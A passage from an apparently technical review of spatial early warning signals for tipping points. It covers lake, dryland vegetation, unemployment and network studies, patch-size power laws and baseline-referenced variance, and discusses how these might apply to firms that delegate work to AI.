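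An alarm required Moran's I to exceed its three-year average by one standard deviation and to have risen almost without interruption over 12 quarters (a Kendall's τ above 0.9, which allows at most three of the 66 pairs of quarters to be out of order). When Halleck Vega and colleagues required two standard deviations, they missed the crises of 2000 and 2008. A lower τ or a shorter window produced false alarms. Moran's I also drifted upwards over the whole period, which they acknowledge makes any single rise hard to interpret. They suggest that clustering might also matter because people who lose their jobs have more trouble finding work in the next department if unemployment is high there too.

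### Which indicators rose

The table gives the direction of each indicator before the transition, or towards it along a gradient. Dashes mark combinations without a result.

| Study | Transition | Control | Variance | Skewness | Neighbour correlation | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cline and colleagues, lake fish | Imposed | Adjacent lake | Rose | Shifted | Rose | Low-frequency variance rose most |
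| Butitta and colleagues, lake algae | Imposed | Unfertilized lake | Rose | – | Rose | Extreme-value index changed |
| Buelo and colleagues, lake algae | Imposed | Unfertilized lake | Little or no warning | – | Little or no warning | – |
| Rindi and colleagues, seaweed | Imposed | Intact transects | Rose | Rose | No rise | Low-frequency variance rose |
| Dai and colleagues, yeast | Imposed | Isolated populations, for comparison | – | – | – | Two fluctuation indicators and recovery length rose |
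| Litzow and colleagues (2008), shelf fish | Observed | None | Rose | – | – | – |
| Litzow and colleagues (2013), crustaceans | Observed | Two stable fisheries | Rose when pooled | Flat | – | – |
| Eby and colleagues, savanna | Inferred | None | Rose | Rose | Rose | Low-frequency variance rose |
| Robinson and Donovan, same savanna | Inferred | None | Weak trend | Weak trend | Rose | – |
| Halleck Vega and colleagues, unemployment | Observed | Quarters without a crisis | – | – | Rose | – |

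Variance has the most successes, but also the most rival explanations, including hiding fish and fishing pressure. Sometimes it rises because part of the system has already changed, as Ratajczak and colleagues (2017) concluded about grassland where shrubs were spreading. They also report that changing management after the variance rose prevented further transitions, so an indicator can be useful to a manager even if it doesn't measure the recovery rate.

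Simulations give no better basis for choosing one indicator in advance. MacLaren and colleagues compared six indicators in four types of model on 35 networks. The best indicator depended on how the system approached its tipping point, although it tended to be skewness or the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). In the Alaskan fisheries, however, skewness was the indicator that stayed flat.

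### The selection problem

In the review by Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, which covers time series as well as snapshots, 67.8 per cent of studies reported that their indicators worked and 3.4 per cent that they failed. Most of the rest had mixed results. The reviewers advise caution about these figures because many tests used simple or laboratory systems, most researchers knew beforehand that a transition had happened, and journals favour positive results. Researchers had used 44 of the 65 indicators only once. The least-used indicators tended to have positive results, whereas variance, autocorrelation and skewness had results of every kind. One would expect this pattern if new indicators that fail tend to go unpublished.

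Managers also need to know how often an indicator gives false alarms, which even an unbiased success rate would not show. Tests on systems that tipped can show how often an indicator rises before a transition, but not how often it rises when no transition is coming. An indicator that was always rising in every system would therefore get a perfect score on these tests.

Studying only records that end in a jump can also create a false signal. A stable system occasionally jumps because several large shocks happen to push it in the same direction. Just before the jump, its values stay unusually far from normal for unusually long, which raises both variance and autocorrelation. The system then appears to recover more slowly, even though its recovery rate never changed.

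Controls address this, but most of the studies above have only one or two. The Alaskan study found different trends in collapsing and stable fisheries, but two stable fisheries are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. Even if the indicators gave no false alarm in either, the true rate could be as high as 78 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The French data include long periods without a crisis, but only a few crises.

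The lake researchers have gone furthest in testing the indicators, though only for time series. *Evaluating the performance of temporal and spatial early warning statistics* combined several experiments with and without added nutrients. Alarms based on the standard deviation over time were 2.5 to 8.3 times as frequent when a lake was approaching a bloom as when it was not. No variable's autocorrelation over time gave true alarms at a higher rate than false ones.

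The usefulness of such a ratio depends on how common transitions are. If 5 per cent of lakes are heading for a bloom, a ratio of 2.5 means that only 12 per cent of the lakes with an alarm are actually heading for one. With a ratio of 8.3, the share rises to 30 per cent, so more than two thirds of the alarms would still be false.

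## Reading the sizes of vegetation patches

On a map that marks each pixel as vegetated or bare, variance and skewness add nothing to a count of vegetated pixels, but patch sizes add information about how the vegetation is arranged. Dryland plants grow in patches separated by bare soil, and in 2007 a group of ecologists proposed that the largest patches disappear as the land approaches desert. If they were right, a manager could look for a warning in a single image.

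### From an image to a list of patches

The analyst classifies each cell as vegetated or bare, joins vegetated cells that are neighbours, and counts the cells in each connected group. In this invented map, # marks vegetation:

```
# # . . . #
. # . # . .
. . # . . #
. . . . # #
# . . . . .
```

If only cells that share an edge are neighbours, the map has six patches, of 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 cells. If cells that touch at a corner are neighbours too, three of these patches merge, leaving four, of 5, 3, 1 and 1 cells. Staver, Asner and colleagues (2019), in *Spatial patterning among savanna trees in high-resolution, spatially extensive data*, chose the corner rule because small gaps in the canopy would otherwise split a clump of trees. They set the minimum height for a tree at 3.5 metres.

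### Two curves and a cut-off

Let N(s) be the number of patches of exactly s cells. The dispute concerns two formulas:

power law: N(s) = C s^(−γ)

truncated power law: N(s) = C s^(−γ) e^(−s/c)

C sets the overall number of patches, and γ sets how quickly patches become rarer as they get larger. The cut-off c is the size beyond which patches become much rarer than the power law predicts. The table compares the power law with and without the cut-off for γ = 2, C = 1,000,000 and c = 100 cells.

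| Patch size in cells | Power law | Truncated power law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 990,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 37 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00005 |

The cut-off barely changes the number of small patches, but an analyst would have to search about 22,000 such landscapes to find one patch of 1,000 cells. Almost all the evidence for a cut-off therefore comes from the rarest patches.

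### Why a straight line is weak evidence

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −γ, and a truncated power law bends downwards. Ecologists used to group patches into size classes, plot the counts on such a graph and fit a line by least squares. The result depends on how the classes are chosen. With equal-width classes, most small patches fall into the first few classes, while many of the classes for large patches hold one patch or none.

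Maximum likelihood needs no classes. It finds the γ under which the observed sizes would have been most probable. For a power law that holds above a smallest size s_min, with sizes treated as continuous, the answer is

γ = 1 + n / [sum of ln(sᵢ/s_min)]

where n is the number of patches, and the standard error is about (γ − 1)/√n. Take five patches of 10, 12, 15, 25 and 80 square metres, with s_min = 10. The logarithms add up to 3.58, so γ is 2.4, with a standard error of 0.6. With 100 patches and the same average logarithm, the standard error would be 0.14.

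The truncated law has no such formula, so software has to search for the best γ and c. The truncated law always fits at least as well as the pure law, because a very large c makes the two identical. Analysts therefore penalize it for its extra parameter, c. Under the commonly used Akaike criterion, the truncated law is preferred only if its log-likelihood exceeds that of the pure law by more than 1.

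Both laws may also be wrong. If the logarithm of patch size follows a bell curve, the sizes are lognormal, which means that patches have a typical size. On logarithmic axes a lognormal is a parabola with slope

slope at size s = −1 − ln(s/m)/σ²

where m is the median size and σ the standard deviation of the logarithms. Meloni, Granzotti and colleagues (2017), in *Scale dependence and patch size distribution*, measured nearly 7,000 patches in south-eastern Spain, and in one of their sets of satellite images σ was 2.16. The slope then changes only from −0.5 to −1.5 between a tenth of the median and ten times the median, which is easy to mistake for a straight line on a noisy graph.

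The lognormal fitted their full data better than either power law in every comparison. When they discarded the smallest half of the patches and the 10 to 15 largest, a power law with an exponent of about 1.1 fitted the remainder almost perfectly. Their plots were mostly between 100 and 1,000 square metres, too small to contain very large patches, which somewhat biases the comparison against the power law. Even so, discarding small patches can make a lognormal distribution look like a power law.

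### Grazing in Spain, Greece and Morocco

In *Spatial vegetation patterns and imminent desertification in Mediterranean arid ecosystems*, Kéfi, Rietkerk and colleagues (2007) originally proposed using the sizes of vegetation patches as an early warning of desertification. They surveyed three sites in each of three countries, with low, medium and high grazing. At each site they laid out 30 lines, 16 or 32 metres long, and defined a patch as an unbroken stretch of vegetation along a line. A power law fitted the three lightly grazed sites, with an exponent γ between 1.06 and 1.23. A truncated power law fitted the other six, with cut-offs between 86 and 254 centimetres.

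The same contrast appeared in three countries with different plants and rainfall, so it is unlikely to be chance. "Low" and "high" grazing were relative, though. The lightly grazed Moroccan site carried 0.9 animals per hectare, about twice as many as the heavily grazed Spanish one. None of the nine sites turned into desert during the study, so the link to desertification came from a model.

The survey method also distorts the sizes. A line is ten times as likely to cross a patch two metres wide as one 20 centimetres wide, so the survey over-represents large patches. The 2007 analysis then discarded every patch size that occurred only once, a step most likely to remove the largest patches. The ecologists treated all nine sites alike, so neither step obviously explains the contrast between sites, but both affect the part of the curve the proposal depends on.

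A more basic objection is that no landscape can follow a pure power law at all sizes. With γ = 1.2 and a fixed number of small patches, allowing patches ten times as large multiplies the total length of vegetation by about six. Land is finite, so even a healthy site must have a cut-off. A pure power law in a survey means only that the cut-off lies beyond the sizes the survey could measure reliably. The finding still holds if it is restated as a claim that grazing lowers the cut-off. An analyst should then estimate c at every site instead of sorting sites into two classes.

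### How plants that help each other produce a power law

In Kéfi and colleagues' model, each cell of a 100 × 100 grid is vegetated, empty or degraded. Plants die at a constant rate, which grazing raises, and leave an empty cell. Seeds can colonize an empty cell, but erosion may degrade it first, and nothing germinates on degraded soil. Neighbouring plants help to restore it:

recovery rate of a degraded cell = r + f × (share of its four neighbours with vegetation)

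In the simulations of grazing, r was 0.0001 and f was 0.9, so a degraded cell with one vegetated neighbour recovered at a rate of about 0.225, more than 2,000 times as fast as a cell with none. Plants therefore spread outwards from existing patches, and large patches persist.

The model produced power laws only when this local help and local seed dispersal were both strong. At a plant mortality of 0.12, patch sizes followed a power law, and at 0.13 and 0.15 they followed a truncated one. As the ecologists made conditions harsher, truncation always appeared shortly before the land became desert, and only then. But it appeared whether vegetation collapsed abruptly or declined gradually to nothing, so even in the model that inspired the indicator, a manager cannot tell from truncation whether a tipping point lies ahead.

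Fernández and Fort's grazing model reverses the warning, because its patch sizes follow a power law when the system is close to collapse. Kéfi and colleagues point to a similar reversal in forests damaged by wind and mussel beds damaged by waves. In those systems damage spreads from cell to cell, so power laws appear when damage is severe, whereas in Kéfi's dryland model vegetation spreads. An analyst has to know which process dominates before deciding whether a power law indicates a healthy ecosystem.

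### Kalahari trees

Scanlon, Caylor and colleagues (2007), in *Positive feedbacks promote power-law clustering of Kalahari vegetation*, used satellite images from a rainfall gradient in southern Africa along which tree cover falls from 65 to 4 per cent. They found that patch sizes followed power laws across a wide range of conditions. Their model combined local help between trees with a limit on total water, and it produced a power law without a threshold.

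An earlier report on the work, *Ecohydrological significance of observed power-law distributions of tree canopy cluster sizes* (2004), describes six sites. Cluster sizes clearly followed power laws at four of the five drier sites, even though tree cover differed greatly among them. They did not at the wettest site, because its trees were dense enough to join into very large clusters. So a site can also depart from a power law because it has too many trees.

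Staver and colleagues used modern methods to fit patch-size distributions from laser maps of ten landscapes in South Africa's Kruger National Park. Patch sizes followed a power law above roughly the size of a single large tree. The exponent averaged 2.72 and showed no trend with rainfall, and coarse-graining the maps hardly changed it. Staver and colleagues caution that many processes generate power laws, so the pattern alone does not identify the cause. Manor and Shnerb (2008), in *From companies to colonies*, likewise found that changing the details of a vegetation model altered the exponent but left the distribution a power law.

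### The Spanish steppes and the reply

In 2009 Maestre and Escudero tested the desertification proposal on 29 steppes along a rainfall gradient in Spain. The truncated law fitted better at every site. They then compared the exponent γ with soil nitrogen, phosphorus and organic carbon, which decline as land degrades. Vegetation cover tracked these soil measures better than γ did. They concluded that managers could monitor cover instead.

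Kéfi, Alados and colleagues replied in *Is the patch size distribution of vegetation a suitable indicator of desertification* (2010) that γ was the wrong quantity to test. The proposed warning sign was the appearance of a cut-off, and in their own data γ had changed inconsistently between medium and high grazing, falling in Spain and rising in Greece and Morocco. They also noted that the fitted exponent had the opposite sign in 22 of the 29 steppes, meaning that medium-sized patches were more common than small ones. A truncated power law describes such data poorly. They argued that cover can also mislead, because a system with a tipping point may collapse at a level of cover that nobody knows in advance.

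The reply is right about γ, but it leaves the indicator with little practical use in that region. If all 29 steppes have a cut-off, either all of them are close to desert or a cut-off is normal there. In both cases, the two-way classification cannot rank them. A lognormal distribution would also put the most common size in the middle of the range, and Meloni and colleagues later found lognormal sizes in the same part of Spain at low, medium and high cover.

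### Power laws from random placement

Patch sizes can shift from a power law to a truncated power law as plant cover falls, even when the plants don't interact. Kéfi, Rietkerk and colleagues (2011), in *Robust scaling in ecosystems and the meltdown of patch size distributions*, filled and emptied the cells of a grid at random. At 64 per cent cover, one patch spanned the grid. At 58 per cent the sizes followed a power law, at 53 per cent a truncated power law, and at 37 per cent an exponential, in which large patches are rarer still.

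The change occurs around the percolation point, the density at which randomly placed cells first connect across the whole grid. This density is 59 per cent if only cells that share an edge count as neighbours, and about 41 per cent if cells that share a corner also count, so the choice of neighbours alone can determine whether a map looks healthy. *Spatial pattern and power function deviation in a cellular automata model* (2015) reports the same sequence in a model of ant nests.

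The remedy is to compare the real map with random maps that have the same cover. In all three ecological models in the 2011 study (dryland plants, mussels, and predators with their prey), interactions produced more large patches than random placement did. A power law at 58 per cent cover could be due to chance, but one at 10 per cent needs another explanation, such as plants helping their neighbours or patchy soil. Kéfi and colleagues also limit comparisons of truncation to similar ecosystems, because the amount of truncation gives only a relative distance from extinction.

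Recent work has not settled what the patterns mean. Kéfi, Génin and colleagues (2024), in *Self-organization as a mechanism of resilience in dryland ecosystems*, combined field surveys from around the world with models and satellite images. They concluded that healthy drylands adjust their spatial structure when water is short and degraded ones do not, so a changing pattern can be a sign of health. *How spatial patterns can lead to less resilient ecosystems* (2025) argues that earlier models overstated the benefits of patterns by assuming endless, flat landscapes. On real land, desert can advance from the edge of the vegetation before any tipping point, so the loss is gradual.

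### Watching patches grow in the Sahel

Repeated maps allow a more direct test. *Empirical analysis of vegetation dynamics and the possibility of a catastrophic desertification* (Weissmann, Kent and colleagues, 2017) compared satellite images of 2.5 million square kilometres of the African Sahel from 1999, 2002 and 2015. If vegetation has two stable states, dense growth should reinforce itself, so large patches should tend to grow and small ones to shrink.

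The results were mixed. Individual pixels, each 30 metres wide, moved towards the average for their level of rainfall, as they would if there were only one stable state. But among small and medium-sized patches, larger ones were more likely to grow, which suggests that vegetation reinforces itself. Both results have other possible explanations. Measurement error makes an unusually green pixel look less green next time, and a larger patch has a longer edge where new pixels can join.

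Weissmann and colleagues reproduced both results in a model with self-reinforcing growth and strong random variation in births and deaths. The transition in the model is gradual and reversible when this variation is strong, and abrupt when it is weak. They think a gradual transition is more likely in the Sahel but have not established this.

They also checked a common shortcut, in which ecologists take two peaks in a histogram of vegetation density as evidence of two stable states. In areas with 550 to 600 millimetres of rain a year, the histogram had two peaks in 1999 and one in 2002, so the conclusion could have depended on which year's image was used. The histogram's shape also had no apparent connection with how patches grew.

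### What a patch of firms would be

For firms, an analyst could define patches by trading links instead of adjacent pixels. This would mean classifying each firm as a heavy AI user or not, joining heavy users that trade with each other, and counting the firms in each connected cluster. Viegas, Takayasu and colleagues (2013), in *Ecosystems perspective on financial networks*, studied connected clusters in a network of about one million Japanese firms and nearly four million trading links. When they removed firms one by one, starting with the largest, the network broke apart after 27 per cent were gone, compared with 24 per cent in a randomly rewired version. Many of the firms still connected at that point were construction companies in three areas where firms had colluded on bids. So a trade network can contain real clusters that are unrelated to a tipping point.

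*Detecting early warning signals of financial crisis in spatial endogenous credit model* (2023) applied patch sizes to a simulated credit market. Its motivation was that a financial system often changes little before a sudden crisis, and that most research on warnings had used time series and neglected spatial structure. Such a simulation can show whether patch sizes give a warning in a market where the modeller has specified the tipping point and the neighbours, but not whether real lenders behave that way.

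For the idea to transfer to AI, the patches would have to consist of the state that is about to be lost, as vegetation patches do in drylands. If the worry is that firms lose the ability to do work without AI, a patch of vegetation corresponds to a cluster of firms that still have people who can do it, and bare soil corresponds to heavy AI users. The counterpart of local help would be firms hiring skilled staff from one another, or suppliers keeping a manual process going because their customers still use it. Without some such effect, the dryland model gives no reason to expect a power law, let alone a meaningful cut-off.

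The analyst would also need data on the actual links between firms. Squartini, van Lelyveld and Garlaschelli (2013), in *Early-warning signals of topological collapse in interbank networks*, examined quarterly lending between Dutch banks from 1998 to 2008. After allowing for differences in how many connections each bank had, they found that the network changed gradually from 2005, well before the crisis. They could not detect this change when they reconstructed the network from partial data on each bank. A survey that collects data on AI but not on firms' trading partners would have the same problem.

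Percolation is a further obstacle, because trade networks connect much more easily than grids. The Japanese firms have about eight links each. If those links were random, scattered heavy users would form a giant cluster once they made up one firm in eight. Highly connected firms lower this threshold. Viegas and colleagues calculated that a failure with a 1.2 per cent chance of passing along each link would spread through the whole network. In a network with few closed loops, a giant cluster would likewise form once 1.2 per cent of firms, chosen at random, were heavy users. At any substantial level of adoption, most heavy users would therefore belong to one cluster, whether or not a tipping point was near. Counting only major suppliers would raise the threshold, but the result would then depend largely on how the analyst defined "major".

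Using regions avoids this problem, but there are too few of them. A country with 100 regions might have 20 patches. If γ = 2, the standard error of its estimate would be 0.22, and only about two patches would contain more than ten regions, so a cut-off would be very hard to detect.

With two surveys of the same firms, an analyst could run something closer to the Sahel test, which does not depend on the shape of a curve. They could check whether firms that hand a task to AI are less likely to take it back when their trading partners have also handed it over, compared with similar firms whose partners have not. If so, delegation may reinforce itself through the network, although partners in the same industry might also share reasons for not going back.

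## Correcting for units that differ from one another

Two surveys of the same firms can also correct for permanent differences between them, which affect every snapshot indicator. Firms and regions have such differences, unlike the cells of a uniform grid. Suppose an analyst measures the share of customer complaints that each of 100 firms resolves without AI. A bank might stay near 78 per cent for years and a phone company near 66, each fluctuating slightly from month to month. Only these fluctuations carry information about recovery, but the spatial variance also includes the lasting gap between the two firms.

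### Structural spread and fluctuation

Write each unit's value as its usual value aᵢ plus its current fluctuation zᵢ:

xᵢ = aᵢ + zᵢ

Its departure from the snapshot's mean is then (aᵢ − ā) + (zᵢ − z̄). Squaring this, adding up over all units and dividing by N − 1 gives

V = variance of the aᵢ + [2 × sum of (aᵢ − ā)(zᵢ − z̄)] / (N − 1) + variance of the zᵢ

Fluctuations average zero, so the middle term does too, and what remains is

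expected V = S + Φ

S is the structural spread, the variance of the units' usual values. Φ (capital phi, unrelated to the autocorrelation φ) is the expected variance of their fluctuations across units. Masuda points out that this result is exact at any distance from a tipping point and for any network of links. On a uniform grid S is zero, so the variance formulas for identical units contain only fluctuations.

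Suppose the firms' usual values have a standard deviation of 6 percentage points, so S = 36. If the recovery rate falls to a quarter of its former value, Φ might rise from 1 to 4. The spatial variance then rises by only 8 per cent, from 37 to 40, although Φ has quadrupled.

The middle term makes this small rise even harder to see, because it averages to zero only over many snapshots. If the 100 firms fluctuate independently, the difference between the two snapshots has a standard error of about 2.8, which is almost as large as the true rise of 3.

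### Why the structural spread can rise or fall

The structural spread also changes as the driver changes. MacLaren and colleagues traced how this happens in simulated networks where each unit has a low and a high state and receives input from its neighbours. When outside stress pushed all units upwards, the best-connected units received the most input and approached tipping first. They pulled away from the rest, so the spread grew.

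When the driver was weakening links, the units' values became more similar. If each link supplies an input of 0.5, a unit with ten links receives 5 and a unit with two receives 1, a gap of 4. If each link supplies only 0.2, they receive 2 and 0.4, and the gap shrinks to 1.6. A network can therefore become more uniform as it approaches collapse. In the example of the 100 firms, if S fell from 36 to 30 while Φ rose from 1 to 4, the spatial variance would fall from 37 to 34, whereas the expected warning is a rise.

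In Masuda's theory, the usual values of all units shift in one fixed pattern near a fold, some further than others. S rises if the units that shift down furthest are already the lowest, and falls if they are the highest. It stays finite but, like the recovery rate, makes half of its change in the last quarter of the driver's approach to the fold. The raw variance can therefore rise sharply near the end without any growth in fluctuations.

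### Skewness, kurtosis and Moran's I on a network

The fluctuations of a connected network also settle into a pattern near a tipping point, because one combination of movements recovers much more slowly than all the others. If vᵢ is how far unit i moves in this pattern and γ is the pattern's random size at the moment of the snapshot, then

xᵢ − x̄ ≈ γ(vᵢ − v̄)

As recovery weakens, γ typically increases, and the variance grows with γ². Kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers are, is the average fourth power of the departures divided by m₂². Skewness and Moran's I also divide by the variance or a power of it, so γ cancels out of all three, and they settle at values that depend on the network.

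Suppose one of four firms moves by 5 when the other three move by 1. The skewness across the firms is 1.15 in the pattern's upward phase and −1.15 in its downward phase, and very close to the tipping point each phase occurs about half the time. The kurtosis is 2.33 in both phases. This could be a rise or a fall, depending on the network's earlier kurtosis, so an analyst who doesn't know the pattern can't tell whether to treat a rise or a fall in kurtosis as the warning.

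The rule that skewness becomes more negative before a collapse depends on an uneven pull towards the usual state, which Masuda's linear theory leaves out. A real network would have both this effect and the one the linear theory describes, along with any skewness in the usual values.

MacLaren and colleagues' simulations show how much the usual values matter. They counted an indicator as successful if it rose at least twice as fast near the tipping point as far from it, or if it first fell and then rose at least as fast. Across their 35 networks, the success rates were:

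| Indicator | Successful cases |
|---|---|
| Coefficient of variation | 76.3% |
| Skewness | 69.4% |
| Variance | 54.3% |
| Standard deviation | 53.7% |
| Moran's I | 48.0% |
| Kurtosis | 42.3% |

Skewness did well here because the best- or worst-connected units pulled away from the others and made the distribution lopsided. On a square grid, where all units have the same connections, it succeeded in only two of ten settings. An indicator's record on grids is therefore a poor guide to its performance on firms. Robinson and Donovan compared indicators on different systems and likewise found that the best choice depended on the system.

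### Subtracting each unit's baseline

Bandara, Yu and Masuda (2026), in *Baseline-referenced spatial early warning signals for tipping points on heterogeneous networks*, propose comparing each unit with its own past. The analyst averages each unit's values over ℓ early snapshots, taken when the system was presumably far from a tipping point. They subtract this baseline from the unit's current value, then take the variance of the differences across units. If the early snapshots are independent of one another and of the current one,

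expected baseline-referenced variance = D + Φ(now) + Φ(then)/ℓ

D is the variance across units in how much each unit's usual value has changed since the baseline. It replaces S, and is zero if no usual value has changed or if all have changed by the same amount. The last term is the error in the baseline, which shrinks as the analyst averages more snapshots.

With a baseline of five snapshots and no change in usual values, the 100 firms start at 1 + 1/5 = 1.2 and reach 4 + 1/5 = 4.2 when Φ rises to 4. The rise is still 3, but it is now a 3.5-fold increase instead of 8 per cent. Because the large usual values no longer multiply the fluctuations, the standard error of the difference also falls from 2.8 to 0.6, which makes the rise almost five standard errors.

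The five baseline snapshots should not also serve as the first points of the series. Each contributes a fifth of its own baseline, so subtracting the baseline removes part of its fluctuation, and its expected variance is 0.8 instead of 1.2. An analyst who included them would see variance rise by 50 per cent as soon as the baseline period ended, even in a stable system.

Bandara and colleagues also tested a version that divides each value by its baseline. This suits units measured on different scales, but a baseline near zero produces very large ratios. A firm that delegated 0.1 per cent of its decisions in 2022 and 2 per cent now would have a ratio of 20, and a few such firms could dominate the variance. Subtraction is safer for delegation data because most firms started close to zero.

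Skewness, kurtosis and Moran's I do not change in a reliable direction under either version. Near the tipping point, they depend on the pattern of movement, which subtracting a fixed baseline does not change.

### How uneven trends undo the gain

The correction works well only while D is small. Suppose the firms' recovery rate never changes, but some firms hand over work to AI faster than others. If their trends have a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points per quarter, after t quarters

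D = (0.25t)²

The baseline-referenced variance rises from 1.2 to 2.2 after four quarters, 5.2 after eight and 10.2 after twelve. By the eighth quarter it exceeds the 4.2 that a fourfold rise in fluctuations would produce. It also accelerates, as a real warning signal would, although every firm follows a straight line and is equally stable.

A more recent baseline leaves less time for trends to diverge, but it removes part of the signal. If the baseline is a single snapshot one quarter old, the expected variance of the differences is

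2Φ(1 − φ)

where φ is the correlation between a firm's fluctuations in successive quarters. When φ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 and the shocks stay the same size, Φ grows 2.3-fold, but this variance grows by only 14 per cent. Slow fluctuations hardly change in a quarter, so most of them cancel in the subtraction.

The baseline therefore has to be at least two return times old, by which point about 14 per cent of a fluctuation remains. For firms that take two years to recover, that means at least four years, which is long enough for their trends to diverge. The analyst could instead fit a separate trend to each firm, but this takes more snapshots, and a trend fitted to a short record also absorbs slow fluctuations.

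### The test on 40 simulated networks

Bandara and colleagues tested their method only in simulations. They used four models: units with a low and a high state, species that benefit one another, an epidemic, and genes that regulate one another. The driver was either the strength of the links or a stress on every unit, and it either rose or fell. They excluded unrealistic combinations of model, driver and direction, which left ten conditions. They ran each condition on 40 networks, 34 of them from real data, which ranged from 29 street gangs in Montreal to 6,927 researchers linked by co-authorship.

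For each combination, they simulated up to 100 evenly spaced values of the driver, let the system settle at each one, and recorded one value per unit. They stopped the series just before the first unit tipped and used the first five snapshots as the baseline. They then used a statistical test to look for a point at which two straight lines fitted the indicator better than one. They counted a success if the improvement was significant, the first line did not slope downwards, and the second was steeper.

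The baseline-referenced variance succeeded on at least 85 per cent of the networks in eight of the ten conditions, and on 60 per cent in the worst condition. When the driver was weakening links, the raw variance succeeded on at most 20 per cent of the networks in each of the four models. Results were similar when the test received the snapshots one at a time, as a monitoring agency would, and the alarms typically came well before the tipping point.

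The baseline snapshots were also the first points of the tested series, which produces some of the artificial rise described above. The indicator still tended to rise in the second half of the series in all ten conditions, so this artifact does not explain the overall result.

They also compared the baseline-referenced variance with the variance of a single unit over time. At each value of the driver, they recorded 200 values from one unit and calculated their variance, repeating this for ten randomly chosen units per network. On average, the single-unit variance did not match the baseline-referenced variance in any condition.

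This advantage is surprisingly large, because 25 of the 40 networks have fewer than 200 units. If both statistics measured only fluctuations of similar strength, 200 nearly independent values from one unit should give a more precise variance than one value from each of 100 units. The advantage may arise partly because a randomly chosen unit can contribute little to the slow pattern. But the baseline-referenced variance also contains D, which a single unit's variance does not.

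In these simulations D was probably the larger part. In three of the four models the shocks were only 0.001 in size. A unit with a recovery rate of 1 then fluctuates by about 0.0007 around its usual value, and a unit with a rate of 0.01 by only 0.007. The usual values are often around 1 or more, so even small differences in how far they move would outweigh the fluctuations. The epidemic model supports this reading. As the infection rate rises towards the threshold, the usual value of every unit stays at zero, so D is zero and only fluctuations can give a warning. The method performed worst in two conditions, and this was one of them.

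In these models, the gap between units' usual values widens before a tipping point, because units slide faster as a fold approaches. However, this widening does not measure the recovery rate, and firms with uneven trends would show it without any tipping point. Every simulation contained a tipping point, so the false-alarm rate in systems without one is unknown. Bandara and colleagues set the monitoring version of their test to give false alarms 5 per cent of the time, but only for an indicator that follows a straight line with random noise. Uneven trends produce a curve instead, which could be mistaken for a warning.

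### Why a fifth of the units was enough

Bandara and colleagues repeated the analysis with between 5 and 100 per cent of the units. Performance hardly declined until they used fewer than about 20 per cent. They tried eight ways of choosing the units, such as taking those with the highest or lowest baselines, and random selection did about as well as any.

Sampling theory explains most of this. Using a fifth of the units makes the standard error of a variance about √5, or 2.2, times as large, which matters little if the variance grows many times over. But precision depends on the number of units sampled, not their share of the total. If units fluctuate independently, sampling 1,000 of 5,000 firms gives a standard error of about 4 per cent of the variance, while sampling six of 30 regions gives 63 per cent.

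This is still encouraging for a survey of firms, since a random sample could replace a census. The baseline-referenced variance also doesn't require data on which firms trade with each other, whereas Moran's I and patch analysis do.

### When all units move together

Subtracting a baseline does not help if the slowest movement shifts every unit by the same amount, because a shared shift still drops out of the spatial variance. How much of the movement remains visible depends on the pattern v:

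visible share = sum of (vᵢ − v̄)² / sum of vᵢ²

If four firms move in the proportions 1, 1, 1 and 5, the spatial variance captures 43 per cent of the pattern's growth. If they move in the proportions 4, 5, 5 and 6, it captures only 2 per cent. Firms facing the same competitive pressure to delegate could easily produce the second pattern.

Differences between units add structural spread, but they also make the units likely to respond unevenly, which keeps some of the slow movement visible. When units are identical and equally connected, none of it is visible. For such systems, Clarke and colleagues suggest estimating how far correlations between units extend relative to the size of the system. If the correlations span most of the system, a snapshot is unlikely to give a warning.

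Shared movement is visible over time, for example in the average across all units. *Eigenvalues of the covariance matrix as early warning signals for critical transitions* proposes tracking the largest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance of the strongest joint pattern. This works even if some units move more than others, but it again requires a series of observations for each unit. Analysts sometimes remove shared movement before computing indicators. *Identifying COVID-19 peaks using early warning signals*, for example, subtracted the regional average from each English local area's case numbers. This helps if the shared movement comes from an outside shock, but it would remove the signal if the shared movement is what is slowing down.

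### Why more units stop helping

The pattern also limits how precise a single snapshot can be. Near the tipping point, the spatial variance is roughly γ² times a constant, and every unit shares the same γ. Surveying more firms measures that one random number more accurately but does not supply another. If γ follows a normal distribution with mean zero, then γ² has a standard deviation of √2 times its mean. Masuda proves that the relative error of the spatial variance tends to √2, or 141 per cent, for any fixed number of units, as long as the slow pattern does not move them all equally. (If the system tips into oscillations instead, the limit lies between 1 and √2.)

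A single snapshot can be badly misleading. In this limit, about a quarter of snapshots would show a variance below a tenth of the expected value.

Precision starts to fall before the limit is reached. Suppose the fluctuations consist of 100 independent patterns, each contributing 1 to a total of 100. One snapshot estimates this total with a standard error of 14 per cent. Now one pattern slows down until it contributes 101. The expected total doubles to 200, but the slow pattern also raises the standard error to about 144, or 72 per cent. Half of all snapshots would show a total below about 145.

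How soon this happens depends on the links between units. In a tightly connected network, one pattern can slow down long before the others. If firms hardly influence one another, many patterns slow down together, and a snapshot of many firms stays precise until the system is much closer to the tipping point. The √2 limit comes from a theory that assumes small fluctuations, so large ones may push a system into its other state before it reaches that limit.

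Averaging over n independent snapshots reduces the relative error to √(2/n), so reducing it to 20 per cent takes 50 snapshots. The snapshots have to be at least about one return time apart, or γ will not have changed enough between them. If the return time is one year, collecting them takes roughly 50 years, during which the system must stay equally close to its tipping point. Estimating the recovery rate from a single unit to the same precision takes about as long.

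Adding separate networks would help, unlike adding units to the same network. Fifty groups of firms with few links between the groups, such as local service industries in different countries, would each have their own γ. A single date could then supply the 50 independent values, if the groups were about equally close to a tipping point and the same shocks did not hit them all.

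## Using units at different stages in place of one unit over time

In space-for-time substitution, an analyst compares units that have already reached different stages instead of waiting for fifty snapshots of one system. Ecologists, for instance, compare forests along a rainfall gradient to predict how a wet forest will change if its climate dries. Applied to AI, the method would use a firm that delegates 60 per cent of its decisions to AI to predict what a firm that now delegates 20 per cent will look like later.

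### Ergodicity and the conditions for substitution

*Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity* uses smoking to illustrate ergodicity, the equality of averages over time and across units. If smoking were ergodic, then in a population where 20 per cent of people smoke, everybody would smoke for 20 per cent of their life. Ergodicity requires that every unit follow the same dynamics and that each unit's average level and dependence on its own past stay constant.

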